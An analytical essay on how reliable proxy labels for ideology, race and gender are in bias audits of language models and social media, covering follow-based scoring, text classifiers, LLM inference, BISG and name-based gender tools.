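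Barberá matched 2,462 ordinary users to Ohio's voter file. Registered Republicans had a higher average score than registered Democrats, and most of them were to the right of most Democrats. But the paper shows this as two distributions and never gives the share of people on the wrong side, so the most obvious test of the method has no error rate. The paper also checked scores against users' self-descriptions. Users whose profiles contained "conservative", "GOP" or "Republican" were generally to the right of those who wrote "independent" or "moderate", who were in turn to the right of those who wrote "liberal", "progressive" or "Democrat". The groups overlapped somewhat, and the paper also gives no error rate for this check.

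Campaign donation records can be used to estimate the error rate of these labels. Barberá matched 2,707 users to donation records. Of the 1,058 users placed to the right of the median voter, 90% had given to Republicans, and of the 1,649 placed to the left, 98% had given to Democrats, so about 95% of the labels were correct. However, campaign donors are unusually committed, and I expect their follows to be more one-sided than other people's.

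Correspondence analysis did worse with people who had told researchers their party. Among Twitter users recruited as Democrats and Republicans for a 2017 experiment, it put 18% of the Democrats and 11% of the Republicans on the wrong side. Most of these misplaced users had described their party ties as weak or moderate.

On a platform with 70 Democrats for every 30 Republicans, those error rates would give a precision of 95% for the Democratic label but only 68% for the Republican one. Real users also include independents, whom the experiment didn't recruit but the method must still label.

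Barberá's scores may track ideology better than they track party. The score of the median user in each state correlated at 0.88 with how liberal the state's residents were on the issues, and at 0.79 with Obama's share of the vote in 2012.

### Counting politicians

Some researchers label users by counting the politicians they follow, without fitting a model. Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) did this in *COMMUNITYLM* to train one copy of GPT-2 on tweets by committed Democrats and another on tweets by committed Republicans, and then question each model as a stand-in for its group. They listed the accounts of 473 Democratic and 457 Republican politicians. Users counted as Democrats if they followed at least six of the listed Democrats and none of the Republicans, and as Republicans if they followed at least two of the listed Republicans and none of the Democrats. Out of 1,074,650 active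 American users, this produced 182,788 Democrats and 72,186 Republicans, together about 24% of the total.

Jiang and colleagues chose the thresholds of six and two to produce a ratio of Democrats to Republicans similar to Twitter's. According to the Pew Research Center, 69% of Twitter users were Democrats and 26% Republicans, a ratio of 2.65 to 1. The thresholds produced a ratio of 2.53 to 1.

The match can't count as evidence that the labels are right, because the researchers chose the thresholds to produce it. Even if they hadn't, it would be weak evidence. If 1,000 users were correctly labelled as 717 Democrats and 283 Republicans, swapping the labels of 200 people in each group would make 400 labels wrong without changing the ratio. Finding out how many labels are wrong requires checking individual people against a source other than the accounts they follow.

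The target of 2.65 to 1 may also have been wrong. Pew's ratio describes everyone on Twitter, including people who follow no politicians, but the rule labels only people who follow several politicians, all from one party. If Republicans make up a larger share of that group than of Twitter as a whole, the labels won't show it, because the thresholds were tuned to match Pew's ratio.

Unequal thresholds can also let people with only a passing interest in politics into the Republican group but not the Democratic one. A woman in Alabama whose only political follows are her two Republican senators is labeled Republican, while a woman in Massachusetts whose only political follows are her two Democratic senators gets no label. If the two groups differ in tone, some of the difference may therefore come from how much they care about politics.

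Jiang and colleagues looked up the follows in February 2022, nearly two years after the last of the tweets they trained on, which date from January 2019 to April 2020. A presidential election and the attack on the Capitol happened in between, and some people presumably changed whom they followed.

### The ANES test

Jiang and colleagues tested their two models against an April 2020 survey by the American National Election Studies (ANES), in which 3,080 adults rated 30 people and groups from 0 to 100, including Donald Trump, Anthony Fauci, labour unions and big business. They used the models to predict which party's supporters gave each item the higher average rating. For each item, each model completed a phrase such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and a classifier scored the completions as positive, neutral or negative. They predicted the party whose model had the more positive average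 score. The best version was right 97.33% of the time, averaged over five runs, or for about 29 of the 30 items.

That result is weaker support for the labels than it seems, because most of the score can be reached without them. Democrats gave the higher rating to 21 of the 30 items, so always answering "Democrats" would score 70%. GPT-3 Curie, an older OpenAI model that had not been trained on the labelled tweets, scored 93.33% when its prompts began with "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican". Training on the labels therefore added at most about one correct item.

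Searching the labelled tweets for surnames and averaging their sentiment also scored 93.33%. In one check, around two-thirds of the tweets that the trained models produced were copied from the training data, which helps explain the matching score.

The test can also give the right answer when many of the labels are wrong. Suppose Democrats rate Biden at 70 on average and Republicans at 20. If 30% of the people given each label really belong to the other party, the averages become 55 and 35, and Democrats still rate him higher. These errors don't matter to an auditor who only wants to know which group likes Biden more, but they are a problem for one who computes an alignment score, because they shrink the gap between the groups from 50 points to 20.

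One result suggests that the labelled users were unusual members of their parties. Both models rated Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate with a large online following, quite highly. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the kind of people who use Twitter.

### People who follow no politicians

In *Most users do not follow political elites on Twitter*, Wojcieszak, Casas and colleagues (2022) checked how many users a following-based method can cover. In a random sample of 1,437,774 users, 59.6% followed none of the 2,624 national politicians, pundits and news outlets on the researchers' list, which included Donald Trump, Joe Biden, Fox News and MSNBC. But 71% of the same users followed at least one account on a list of 1,000 celebrities.

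Coverage shrinks further at each step towards a usable label:

| | Users | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Follow at least one political account | 580,921 | 40.4% |
| Follow three or more | about 331,000 | 23% |
| Received an ideology score | 180,203 | 13% |
| Labelled liberal or conservative | 151,063 | 10.5% |

The last row leaves out moderates. Wojcieszak and colleagues called users below 0 liberal but required a score above 1.2 for a conservative, which is one way of allowing for a scale whose zero is on the left. Liberals outnumbered conservatives by more than three to one among those who remained. (Their main findings held when they divided the moderates between the two sides.)

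CommunityLM's 24% looks better than this, but Jiang and colleagues started with people who posted regularly, whereas a random sample includes many who hardly post. Barberá's sample was narrower than either. Nearly 33 million accounts followed at least one political account on the American list, but only 301,537 (0.9%) passed the filters. Many of the rest were spam, inactive or outside the United States, but Barberá also required users to follow at least three political accounts and to have mentioned Obama or Romney at least three times in the months before the 2012 election.

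Low coverage matters less when an auditor is sampling political posts than when the auditor wants to know what conservatives as a whole think. The 13% of users who received a score made 86% of the sample's shares of posts by the listed accounts, so most political posts come from users the auditor can label. But the conservatives with labels are the ones who follow politics closely, and the auditor has to guess about the others.

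Even among people with labels, those further from the center tweet more about politics. Users near the middle of Barberá's scale, between −0.5 and +0.5, made up almost 40% of the sample but sent only 21% of its tweets about Obama and Romney. Conservatives between +0.5 and +1.5 sent an average of 118 each, and liberals between −1.5 and −0.5 sent 82. If an auditor pools the tweets, the reference group will sound more extreme than its average member. Taking an equal number of tweets from each person would fix this part of the problem.

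Wojcieszak and colleagues found that about 90% of the political accounts people followed were on their own side. That result is partly due to the method, because they used follows to work out which side people were on. Their evidence on sharing is a little more independent. Users shared 13 posts from their own side for every one from the other, and when they added a comment to a post from the other side, it was negative about two-thirds of the time.

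A 10% rate of crossing over is low enough for Barberá's model, which weighs all of a user's follows together. It's a bigger problem for CommunityLM's rule, which leaves a user unlabeled after a single follow on the other side. If each follow had an independent 10% chance of crossing over, someone who follows six politicians would have a 53% chance of following only one side, and someone who follows twenty would have a 12% chance. Real crossings are probably concentrated among fewer people, so the rule would exclude fewer users than these figures imply. Still, it tends to drop people who follow many politicians, including some strong partisans who also follow the other side to monitor it.

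### Agreement with links and surveys

If follows and links are both decent evidence of ideology, they should usually give the same person the same label. *Engaging Politically Diverse Audiences on Social Media* (Saveski, Beeferman and colleagues, 2021) reports the most impressive figure, a correlation of 0.99 between scores from follows and scores from links.

But for each tweet by a news outlet, they compared the average scores the two methods gave to everyone who had retweeted it. Averaging removes most individual errors. If a score typically misses a person's true position by one point in a random direction, the average for 100 people typically misses by a tenth of a point. The outlets also ranged from the *New York Times* to Breitbart, whose audiences are far apart by any measure. The two methods could therefore agree almost perfectly about audiences and still disagree about many individuals,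 which matters because auditors label individuals.

Saveski and colleagues ended up using links, mainly for coverage. Links gave them more data for 93% of the tweets, usually because they could score more of the retweeters. Link labels generally have low coverage, but it was higher here because people who retweet news outlets are likely to share links.

*News Sharing on Social Media* (Eady, Bonneau and colleagues, 2024) introduces a link-based score that is closer to Barberá's method. It uses the same squared distance, with news sites in place of politicians and the number of links in place of a yes-or-no follow, so nobody has to rate the outlets first. The *Online Appendix for "News Sharing on Social Media"* compares the scores with the answers of people who took a 2016 YouGov survey and shared their Twitter names. The scores correlated at 0.78 with respondents' positions on eight issues,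 0.71 with where they placed themselves from left to right, and 0.69 with party.

These are good results for a proxy, especially since the three survey measures correlated with each other at only 0.64 on average. Proxy labels and survey answers disagree partly because they define ideology differently. But only 481 of the 1,341 respondents (36%) had posted the five news links needed for a score, so the figures describe only those who posted the most news links.

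The appendix also reports that, among users with a following-based score, those who had shared at least five news links were more polarised than the rest. This could skew comparisons of the two kinds of label, because a comparison can include only people who have both. These are mostly people with strong views, whom any method is likely to label correctly. High agreement among them would be a poor guide to how accurate the labels are for users who follow three politicians and post about football.

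### After free access ended

Barberá's method needs the complete follower list of every politician in the model. Researchers used to download these lists for free, but Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023. This affected link labels less, because old collections of tweets already contain the links. The tweets don't show whom each user follows, so unless somebody saved the lists at the time, an auditor has to pay for access to add following-based labels, and even then would get today's follows instead of those from when the tweets appeared.

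Saved lists get less useful each year. By late 2022, 335 of 1,176 participants in the 2017 experiment had closed their accounts or restricted access to them, and another 137 followed too few political accounts to be scored. The politicians' scores also become outdated. Researchers have often placed new users with account scores based on follows from 2015. When a team recalculated them in 2022, Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton had all moved about halfway towards zero. The more likely explanation is that they gained followers who disagreed with them as they became better known, not that all three became so much more moderate. Using an up-to-date list moved some misplaced Democrats back to the correct side, though others stayed well to the right.

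Bluesky, a network much like Twitter, makes its users' follows public, so auditors could use the method there, but the available studies have mostly labelled people in other ways. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) scored users by the links they shared, including only those who had shared at least five links to rated sites. It classed 74.6% of them as left-leaning, 18.2% as centrist and 7.2% as right-leaning, counting users as centrist only if their average score was exactly zero. With so few conservatives, a scale based on follows might mainly separate progressives from moderate Democrats, and an auditor who read it as a liberal-conservative scale would mislabel many of the moderates.

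*PolitiSky24* (2025) labels Bluesky users by their stance towards the main candidates in the 2024 presidential election. Stance towards a candidate is a narrower trait than party or ideology, since a lifelong conservative may oppose Trump. On Facebook, the nearest equivalent to following a politician is liking their page. Gaisbauer and colleagues cite earlier work in which these likes measured ideology about as well as follows did on Twitter. To use them, an auditor outside Facebook would first need data on who likes which pages.

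## Labels predicted from what people write

Links and follows leave most users without a label, but everyone in a collection of tweets has written something. Many researchers therefore take the few users whose links or follows clearly point to one side, train a classifier to tell the two sides apart by their writing, and use it to label everyone else. This raises coverage from a few per cent of users to nearly all of them, but the classifier can add mistakes to those already in the link or follow labels.

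### From a few labels to a million

Rao and colleagues added a second pass to their pandemic study because they had link scores for so few users. They joined each user's tweets into one document, removed the hashtags, links and usernames, and used a tool called fastText to turn the document into an embedding, here a list of 700 numbers. Texts that use similar language get similar numbers. A logistic regression then gives each number a weight and converts the total into a probability:

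$$P(\text{conservative}) = \operatorname{logit}^{-1}\!\left(w_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{700} w_k x_k\right)$$

where the *x*'s are the numbers in the embedding, the *w*'s are the weights, and logit⁻¹ is the same function as in Barberá's model. Training consists of finding the weights that best fit the users who already have labels. Nobody specifies which words are political. Any regular difference between the two sides' writing can affect the weights, including differences in region, religion or temper.

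On users left out of the training, this classifier matched the link label 95.1% of the time, compared with 72.9% for a version that used only hashtags. But all the test users came from the top and bottom 30% of link scores. Rao and colleagues then applied the classifier to the rest of their 2.4 million users, many of whom presumably fall in the middle.

In *Polarized Online Discourse on Abortion*, Rao, Chang and colleagues (2023) used the same approach on 3.5 million tweets about abortion, written by 1.1 million users in 2022. They first labeled users with link scores of 0.4 or less as liberal and those with scores of 0.6 or more as conservative (the midpoint was apparently 0.5 this time, not 0). They then trained a logistic regression on the embeddings of these users' tweets and used it to label the remaining users.

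The method labeled 867,015 users as liberal and 233,557 as conservative, which together make up every user in the data. No one was labeled moderate or left unlabeled, however little they had written.

### Checking the abortion labels

The abortion classifier reached an F1 score of 0.86 in five-fold cross-validation, in which the researchers split the link-labelled users into five parts and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other four. The score shows that writing predicts the link labels quite well among people who post links. It can't reveal mistakes in those labels, because the researchers scored the predictions against them. If a Republican was labelled "liberal" because he posted angry links to CNN, a prediction of "liberal" for him counts as correct.

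An F1 score against proxy labels is therefore consistent with a wide range of true accuracies. Suppose the links give the correct label for 85% of people, and the classifier agrees with the links for 86%. The classifier's true accuracy could be anywhere from 71%, if the links are right in every case of disagreement, to 99%, if they are wrong in every such case.

Rao and colleagues also compared their abortion labels with two sets of labels based on follows, and they agreed 83% and 81% of the time. This is better evidence, since follows are separate from the tweets. But 79% of the users in the abortion data were labelled liberal. If the users in the comparison had a similar split, labelling everyone liberal would have given about 79% agreement. An auditor would want to see the agreement rate for conservatives alone.

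In the third check, which was geographic, the share of users labelled conservative in each state correlated at 0.79 with the state's conservative vote share. As with the audiences of news outlets, averaging over many people hides individual errors. A correlation also doesn't measure whether the shares are too high or too low overall. If the classifier missed half the conservatives in every state, it would label 30% of users conservative in a state where 60% were and 20% in a state where 40% were, but the correlation would be the same. The correlation therefore can't show whether the 21% of users labelled conservative is a fair estimate of the share of conservatives on Twitter or a serious undercount.

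Finally, users labelled conservative were more likely to post hashtags such as "makeabortionunthinkable", and users labelled liberal were more likely to post "abortionisahumanright". The labels clearly aren't random, but people who post slogans are the easiest to classify, and the other words they write also tend to reveal their politics.

None of the four checks compares a label with how the person would describe their own politics. The estimates may still be highly accurate, as Rao and colleagues conclude.

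### Politicians, partisans and everyone else

Studies that test classifiers on different types of users find a steep drop in accuracy. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, built separate test sets of politicians, of users who named their party or ideology in their profiles, and of "modest" users who discussed politics without declaring a side. To find the modest users, they started with 10,000 random Americans and asked crowd workers to judge up to ten political tweets from each potential modest user. The workers agreed on a label for about 3% of the original 10,000, so even this group is more political than most people on Twitter.

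In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017) got better labels for ordinary users by asking them to place themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. They recruited 3,938 people through a survey company and downloaded their tweets. For comparison, they collected 13,651 users who followed all four listed politicians from one side and none of the four from the other. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen liberal as more liberal than a randomly chosen conservative. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The figures below are for their classifier based on political words.

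| Source | Users tested | Basis of the trusted label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Ruths | Politicians | Party of office-holder | 91% accuracy |
| | Users who declare a side | Profile | 84% accuracy |
| | Modest users | Crowd workers | 68% accuracy |
| Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues | Followers of one side's politicians | Follows | 0.972 AUC |
| | Very liberal or very conservative | Survey | 0.785 AUC |
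| | Liberal or conservative | Survey | 0.679 AUC |
| | Moderately liberal or conservative | Survey | 0.590 AUC |

The 68% accuracy is only 8 percentage points better than labeling everyone a Democrat, since 157 of the 262 modest users (60%) were Democrats. When Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues tried to predict users' positions on the full seven-point scale, their best method was right 27.6% of the time, compared with 19.6% for always guessing the most common answer.

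Most people's politics are hard to predict from their writing, mainly because they rarely write about politics. Political terms made up nearly 3% of the words written by people who followed one side's politicians. Among survey respondents, they made up 0.76% for the most extreme groups and 0.36% for moderates. Cohen and Ruths also found that the topics the two parties' supporters wrote about overlapped more among politically modest users (61%) than among politicians (37%).

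Classifiers also transfer badly from one type of user to another. When Cohen and Ruths trained a classifier on one of their three groups of users and tested it on another, accuracy ranged from 54% to 72%. (The paper's text gives 11% for one of these combinations, which is inconsistent with its table.) This matters for the second pass because it trains on people who post links to partisan news and then labels people who don't.

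Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic in *Party Prediction for Twitter*. They tested many methods on the same users, and a modern language model trained on tweets identified the party of 97.6% of them. They also found that methods based on retweets or follows lost little accuracy when trained on politicians and tested on the public. But their sample of the public consisted of people with words such as "conservative" or "Biden" in their profiles, much like the declared partisans in Cohen and Ruths's study. Better models have probably improved accuracy on that group, but it is harder to say how well they do on people who never mention a side.

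Other methods show a similar but smaller drop in accuracy. *I Won the Election!* (2021) used a tool that infers politics from users' interests. In earlier tests, the tool was 92% accurate for US senators and 85% accurate for users who stated their politics. It agreed with a researcher's judgement for 80.5% of another 200 users. *Quantifying Search Bias* (2017) explains some of the errors. The self-declared Democrats whom the tool labelled correctly had interests such as science and technology, and the correctly labelled Republicans had interests such as the military. The tool often mislabelled people whose interests resembled those of the other party.

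In a Polish study, *Does Twitter know your political views?* (2022), the classifier also recognised supporters of smaller parties less reliably than supporters of big ones. It reached an F1 score of 0.85 with 13 posts per person, but only for people whose likes went overwhelmingly to one party.

### Anger in the label and anger in the result

Rao and colleagues labelled users from their tweets, then compared the tone of the two groups' tweets. Conservatives' tweets were more often angry (50% against 44%), toxic (10% against 8%) and hateful (5% against 2%). But tone may have helped decide who was labelled conservative. If an angry post makes that label more likely, the differences partly reflect how the classifier assigns labels.

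An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Take 1,000 conservatives and 1,000 liberals, and let exactly half of each group be angry, so that there is no real difference to find. The classifier is somewhat more inclined to label angry people conservative:

| | People | Labelled conservative | Labelled liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry conservatives | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| Calm conservatives | 500 | 350 | 150 |
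| Angry liberals | 500 | 150 | 350 |
| Calm liberals | 500 | 50 | 450 |

The classifier labels 80% of these people correctly, which is respectable. But 60% of those it labels conservative are angry, compared with 40% of those it labels liberal, when there is no real difference between the two groups. A much weaker association between anger and conservatives would be enough to produce a six-point gap, the size of the one in the abortion study. The classifier would only have to recognise 83% of angry conservatives and 77% of calm ones, and mislabel 23% of angry liberals and 17% of calm ones. If it associated anger with liberals instead, it could hide a real difference.

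Tone carries some information about ideology. In the survey data of Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues, predictions from emotional words alone correlated at 0.145 with people's self-reported leaning, about half the correlation for the best set of word groups. Very conservative people used more joyful words than very liberal people, and moderate liberals used more angry words than moderate conservatives. This is roughly the reverse of the abortion result, though it covers everything people tweeted about rather than one bitter dispute. A reader can't tell how much of the six points is real without knowing how heavily the abortion classifier relied on tone.

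The problem is probably worse for the study's findings about topics. Conservatives wrote about the rights of the fetus in 16% of their tweets and liberals in 4%, and conservatives used words such as "baby" and "unborn" that liberals avoided. Those words must be among the best clues to a person's side in tweets about abortion. A liberal Catholic who often writes about the unborn is likely to be labelled conservative, and her tweets will then count as evidence that conservatives write about the unborn.

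This could also affect the finding that each side is hostile to the other's favourite themes. When the subject was religion, 56% of liberals' tweets were angry, compared with 41% of conservatives'. Liberals who write warmly about their church are most at risk of being labelled conservative, and mislabelling them makes the remaining liberals look angrier about religion than liberals really are.

It is unclear whether this applies to the audit of 36 models by He and colleagues. They don't mention a second pass, but the pandemic study whose method they cite took its final labels from text. If they did the same, the classifier partly determined the "liberal" and "conservative" tone that they compared with the models' tone. Repeating the comparison using only the users labelled by their links would avoid this circularity, but that group would be smaller and less typical.

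A more thorough solution is to get the labels from the people themselves. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) did this to test whose posts language models would recommend. Three models chose ten posts at a time from sets of 100, drawn from 10,000 posts by 1,000 survey respondents whose age, race, ideology and other traits were known. Even when the models received only the text, they over-represented people aged 65 and over by 3.5 percentage points.

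The models were more likely to recommend posts about news and social issues, which made up 49% of posts by the oldest authors and 15% of posts by those under 25. If Pagan and colleagues had guessed ages from the text, they might have classified a 20-year-old who posts about Congress as an older person. The models' tendency to recommend news would then have looked like an even stronger tendency to recommend older authors. Because the researchers had true ages, they could separate the effect of age from that of topic. When they controlled for topic, length, sentiment and similar features, the typical association between a demographic trait and being recommended shrank by about a third.

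### Asking a language model to guess

Auditors no longer have to train a classifier, because they can prompt a general-purpose language model to guess a person's politics from their writing. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 3,511 Debate.org members who had identified themselves as Democrats or Republicans. It scored an F1 of 0.647 from a single argument, where random guessing would score 0.5. Combining its predictions from several arguments by the same person raised the score to 0.685 for non-political subjects and 0.750 for politics.

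On Reddit the scores were higher, at 0.799 and 0.829. But Reddit users don't state their party, so Lee and colleagues used people whose comments were popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum. The higher scores may therefore reflect more partisan users, as in the earlier studies. (Human annotators agreed with 92% of these labels by majority vote, but they too were judging from the comments.)

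GPT-4o also rated its confidence in each guess. Its least confident guesses were hardly better than chance, while its most confident ones scored above 0.8. An auditor could keep only the confident labels, but they would come disproportionately from people who write about politics or related subjects. On Debate.org, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.742 for members' arguments about religion and did much worse with sports, music and fashion. Newer models may be better at picking up faint clues, but they still need the text to contain some.

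Language models can also infer chatbot users' traits from their conversations. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) removed everything users had explicitly said about themselves and asked a language model to infer their traits from the remaining text. The model scored an F1 of 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always choosing the most common group. It could usually infer gender and country from the first 5% of a person's history, while inferring age typically took 70%.

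The paper attributes these results partly to leftover clues and partly to stereotypes. Stereotypes can raise the average score while making the labelled groups unrepresentative. If the model tends to label people who ask about engines as men, the users labelled women will include too few women who ask about engines. If an audit then found that the chatbot gives women less technical answers, the difference could be due to the questions they asked as much as to their gender.

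Predicting age has a similar problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six leading models, points out that formal writing and older authors tend to go together in text collected from the web, so a model can seem good at recognising age when it is really recognising formality. The study separates the two with examples that go against the stereotype.

The errors also differ between models. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), GPT-4o was less accurate about the politics of conservatives than of liberals, while o3, from the same company, was less accurate about liberals. Both were worse at judging the age and social class of women than of men. A smaller model based on Llama 3 labelled no accounts female. Two auditors with the same posts could therefore reach different conclusions about a political gap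 if they used different models to label people.

Labels that combine several traits are wrong more often than labels for a single trait. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), GPT models given only the names on 263 X profiles correctly inferred gender for 94%, race for 69% and age group for 35%. They got all three right for 23%, the product of the three rates. An auditor studying young Hispanic women would have few reliable labels, particularly since the models often confused Hispanic and white users.

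An auditor also cannot count on a model to give no answer when it has too little evidence. The web-browsing models guessed demographics even for suspended accounts, apparently inferring gender mainly from the name.

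## Race and gender inferred from names, addresses and dialect

Auditors often know people's names but little else about them. A bank has the surname and address of everyone who applies for a loan, and a chatbot may store a user's first name. In the United States, surnames and neighbourhoods differ by race, and first names differ by gender, so auditors have long used them as evidence of those traits.

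Audits of language models also use names to test whether a model's answer changes when the prompt contains, for example, "Latoya" instead of "Meredith". These tests have no real user to mislabel, but a name can suggest class, age or region as well as race, and the model may react to one of those.

### Surnames and addresses

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) is a widely used method for estimating race from a surname and an address. American regulators relied on it in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, according to Chen and colleagues. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give its formula, which can be written as

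$$P(\text{group } r) = \frac{q_r\,h_r}{\sum_k q_k\,h_k}$$

where *q*ᵣ is the share of people with the person's surname who belong to racial group *r*, usually taken from census tables, and *h*ᵣ is the share of everyone in group *r* who lives in the person's area. The bottom line adds up the same product for every group, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a country has 40 million Black residents, 200 million white residents and nobody else, and 40% of the people with a certain surname are Black. One of them lives in a neighbourhood of 3,000 Black and 2,000 white people. That neighbourhood holds 0.0075% of the country's Black residents and 0.001% of its white residents, so the probability that this person is Black is

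$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.0075}{0.4 \times 0.0075 + 0.6 \times 0.001} = 83\%$$

For someone with the same surname in a neighbourhood of 500 Black and 4,500 white people, the answer is 27%. (It would be a mistake to put the first neighbourhood's own racial make-up, 60% Black, into the formula. That would give 50% instead of 83%, because it counts the small size of the Black population twice.)

BISG assumes that surname and location are unrelated among people of the same race. Xin and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when relatives who share a surname live near each other. It can also fail because the racial categories are broad. For example, both Filipino and Hispanic people have the surname Santos. If a Mr Santos lives in an area whose Asian residents are nearly all Vietnamese, BISG treats those neighbours as evidence that he is Asian, although hardly any of them would be called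 Santos.

A variant called BIFSG also uses the first name. It multiplies each product in the formula by *f*ᵣ, the share of group *r* with the person's first name. If 0.2% of Black people and 0.05% of white people have a certain first name, the odds that a person with that name is Black are multiplied by four. The probability rises from 83% to 95% for the person in the first neighbourhood and from 27% to 60% for the person in the second, whose hard label changes from white to Black. BIFSG also assumes that first names are unrelated to surname and address within each race.

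Inferring race from first names requires a table of first names by race, and these tables can be skewed. Kozlowski and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, used a table built from mortgage applications, in which white and Asian people were over-represented and Black and Hispanic people under-represented. They reweighted the groups to match the census. Reweighting corrects the size of each group, but it can't correct for any differences in first names between, for example, Black people who apply for mortgages and those who don't.

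In a study of how labelling errors affect measured gaps in insurance prices, Xin and colleagues compared BIFSG labels with the race that 1.85 million North Carolina voters had reported. Precision, which the paper calls accuracy, was 86% for the white label and 74% for the Black label. Recall, which can be calculated from the same table, was 91% for white voters, 65% for Black voters and 13% for people outside the four main groups. BIFSG labelled about a third of Black voters as white.

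Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) infers race from surname and address, so its errors depend partly on where people live. A Black family in a mostly white suburb is more likely to be labelled white than a Black family with the same surname in a mostly Black part of the city. People BISG labels Black are therefore more likely than Black people in general to live in Black neighbourhoods. If those neighbourhoods are also poorer, an auditor who compares loan approvals by BISG label is partly comparing rich and poor areas.

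### Who gets the wrong label

Auditors mostly infer gender from first names. The usual tools look up how often each name belongs to a woman or a man in a reference list and choose the more common gender. If 77% of people called Leslie are women, the tools label every Leslie a woman, and 23% of those labels are wrong. A better algorithm can't fix this, because the name doesn't show which Leslies are men.

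Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, measured the errors by asking people their gender and race. They emailed researchers who had published articles in sociology, economics and communication journals, received 19,924 usable replies (a 14% response rate), and compared the answers with the labels from four gender tools and four race tools.

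The most popular tool for inferring gender from names, genderize.io, was wrong for 4.6% of people overall, and 3.5 times as often for women as for men. It mislabelled 43% of Chinese women, compared with 13% of Chinese men. One cause is the conversion of names into Latin letters, which turns two different Chinese names, one masculine and one feminine, into "Zhang, Wei".

With error rates like these, an auditor comparing a chatbot's answers to 100 Chinese women and 100 Chinese men would classify 130 of them as men. A third of those 130 would be women, so a real difference in how the chatbot treated women and men would look much smaller than it was.

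Non-binary people always get the wrong label because the tools have only two. Genderize.io mislabelled 57% of transgender people, but 92% of those it mislabelled were also non-binary. Its error rate for transgender men was 8%. Most of its errors for transgender people therefore came from the limited set of labels rather than the difficulty of guessing gender from a name that someone had changed. In *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, Santamaría and Mihaljević (2018) consider asking people their gender the best method, both for accuracy and ethically, but accept that this isn't feasible in large studies of historical records.

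Race labels were less accurate. Lockhart and colleagues counted a label as correct if it matched any category a person had chosen, so either label was correct for someone who had chosen both Black and white. Even under that generous rule, the best tool was wrong for 14% of people overall. It was wrong for between 55% and 80% of people who were Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern and North African, or who described themselves as "other", but for fewer than 10% of white, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese people. Black Americans are hard to identify by name partly because, as a legacy of slavery, many have the same names as white Americans.

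Misclassification can leave a small group almost absent from the data. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* (2026) cites a study of 24 US states and Puerto Rico in which existing datasets misclassified more than 80% of people who called themselves American Indian or Alaska Native. Those datasets determined race in several ways, so BISG and similar methods account for only part of that figure.

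Auditors can keep only the labels that a tool is confident about, but this partly replaces misclassification with selection bias. *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, a comparison of three tools, found that confidence thresholds reduced mistakes among the people who kept a label but left many more people without one, especially people from Asian countries. Lockhart and colleagues still found large differences between groups when they used a 99% confidence threshold.

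Correcting everyone in a group by the same amount doesn't work well either. Among Black scholars, the error rate differed between those with a parent who had a PhD and those whose parents had not attended college, though the paper is inconsistent about which of them the tool mislabelled more often. Among Indian scholars, the difference was in the opposite direction. A correction that treats all Black people as equally likely to be mislabelled would therefore distort any comparison related to class.

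These rates describe academics who publish in English and answered a survey, so they won't carry over exactly to chatbot users. Lockhart and colleagues expect the rates for particular groups, such as Chinese women, to be more stable than the overall rates, which depend on who is in the data. They also note that name-based labels are the right ones for studying how others treat people based on their names. An employer who sees only "Lakisha" on an application reacts to the name, regardless of how the applicant identifies, and so does a language model.

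### OpenAI's name study

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, tested whether ChatGPT answered the same request differently depending on the user's name. The models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, are now old, but the study is still a useful example because it used real requests. The OpenAI team generated new answers to 1.1 million opening messages that ChatGPT subscribers had sent in late 2023 and early 2024, changing only the first name the chatbot had on file.

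For gender, one audit used the 15 most common female and 15 most common male names among Americans born since 1960, each given to one gender more than 98% of the time. For race, it took 320 names from earlier research, covering Asian, Black, Hispanic and white men and women.

GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers without being shown which name had produced which. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. Because a chatbot's answers vary even when the name stays the same, some pairs will fit a stereotype by chance. The researchers therefore subtracted the percentage of pairs that showed the reverse of the stereotype. If 3% of pairs advised the woman to become a nurse and the man a doctor, and 2% did the opposite, the score would be 1%.

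Across a random sample of requests, the score for gender was below 0.1%. The score was highest for requests to write a story, at over 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and under 1% for the other models. The team found no significant difference in answer quality by gender or race.

The gender result is more reliable than the race results. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with those of human raters at 0.86 for gender, but at 0.67 for comparisons of Black and white names and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. Scores were roughly twice as high when the chatbot got the name from ChatGPT's memory feature as when it got the name from a profile written by the user. Scores were lower when the researchers replaced the name with the statement "I'm a woman".

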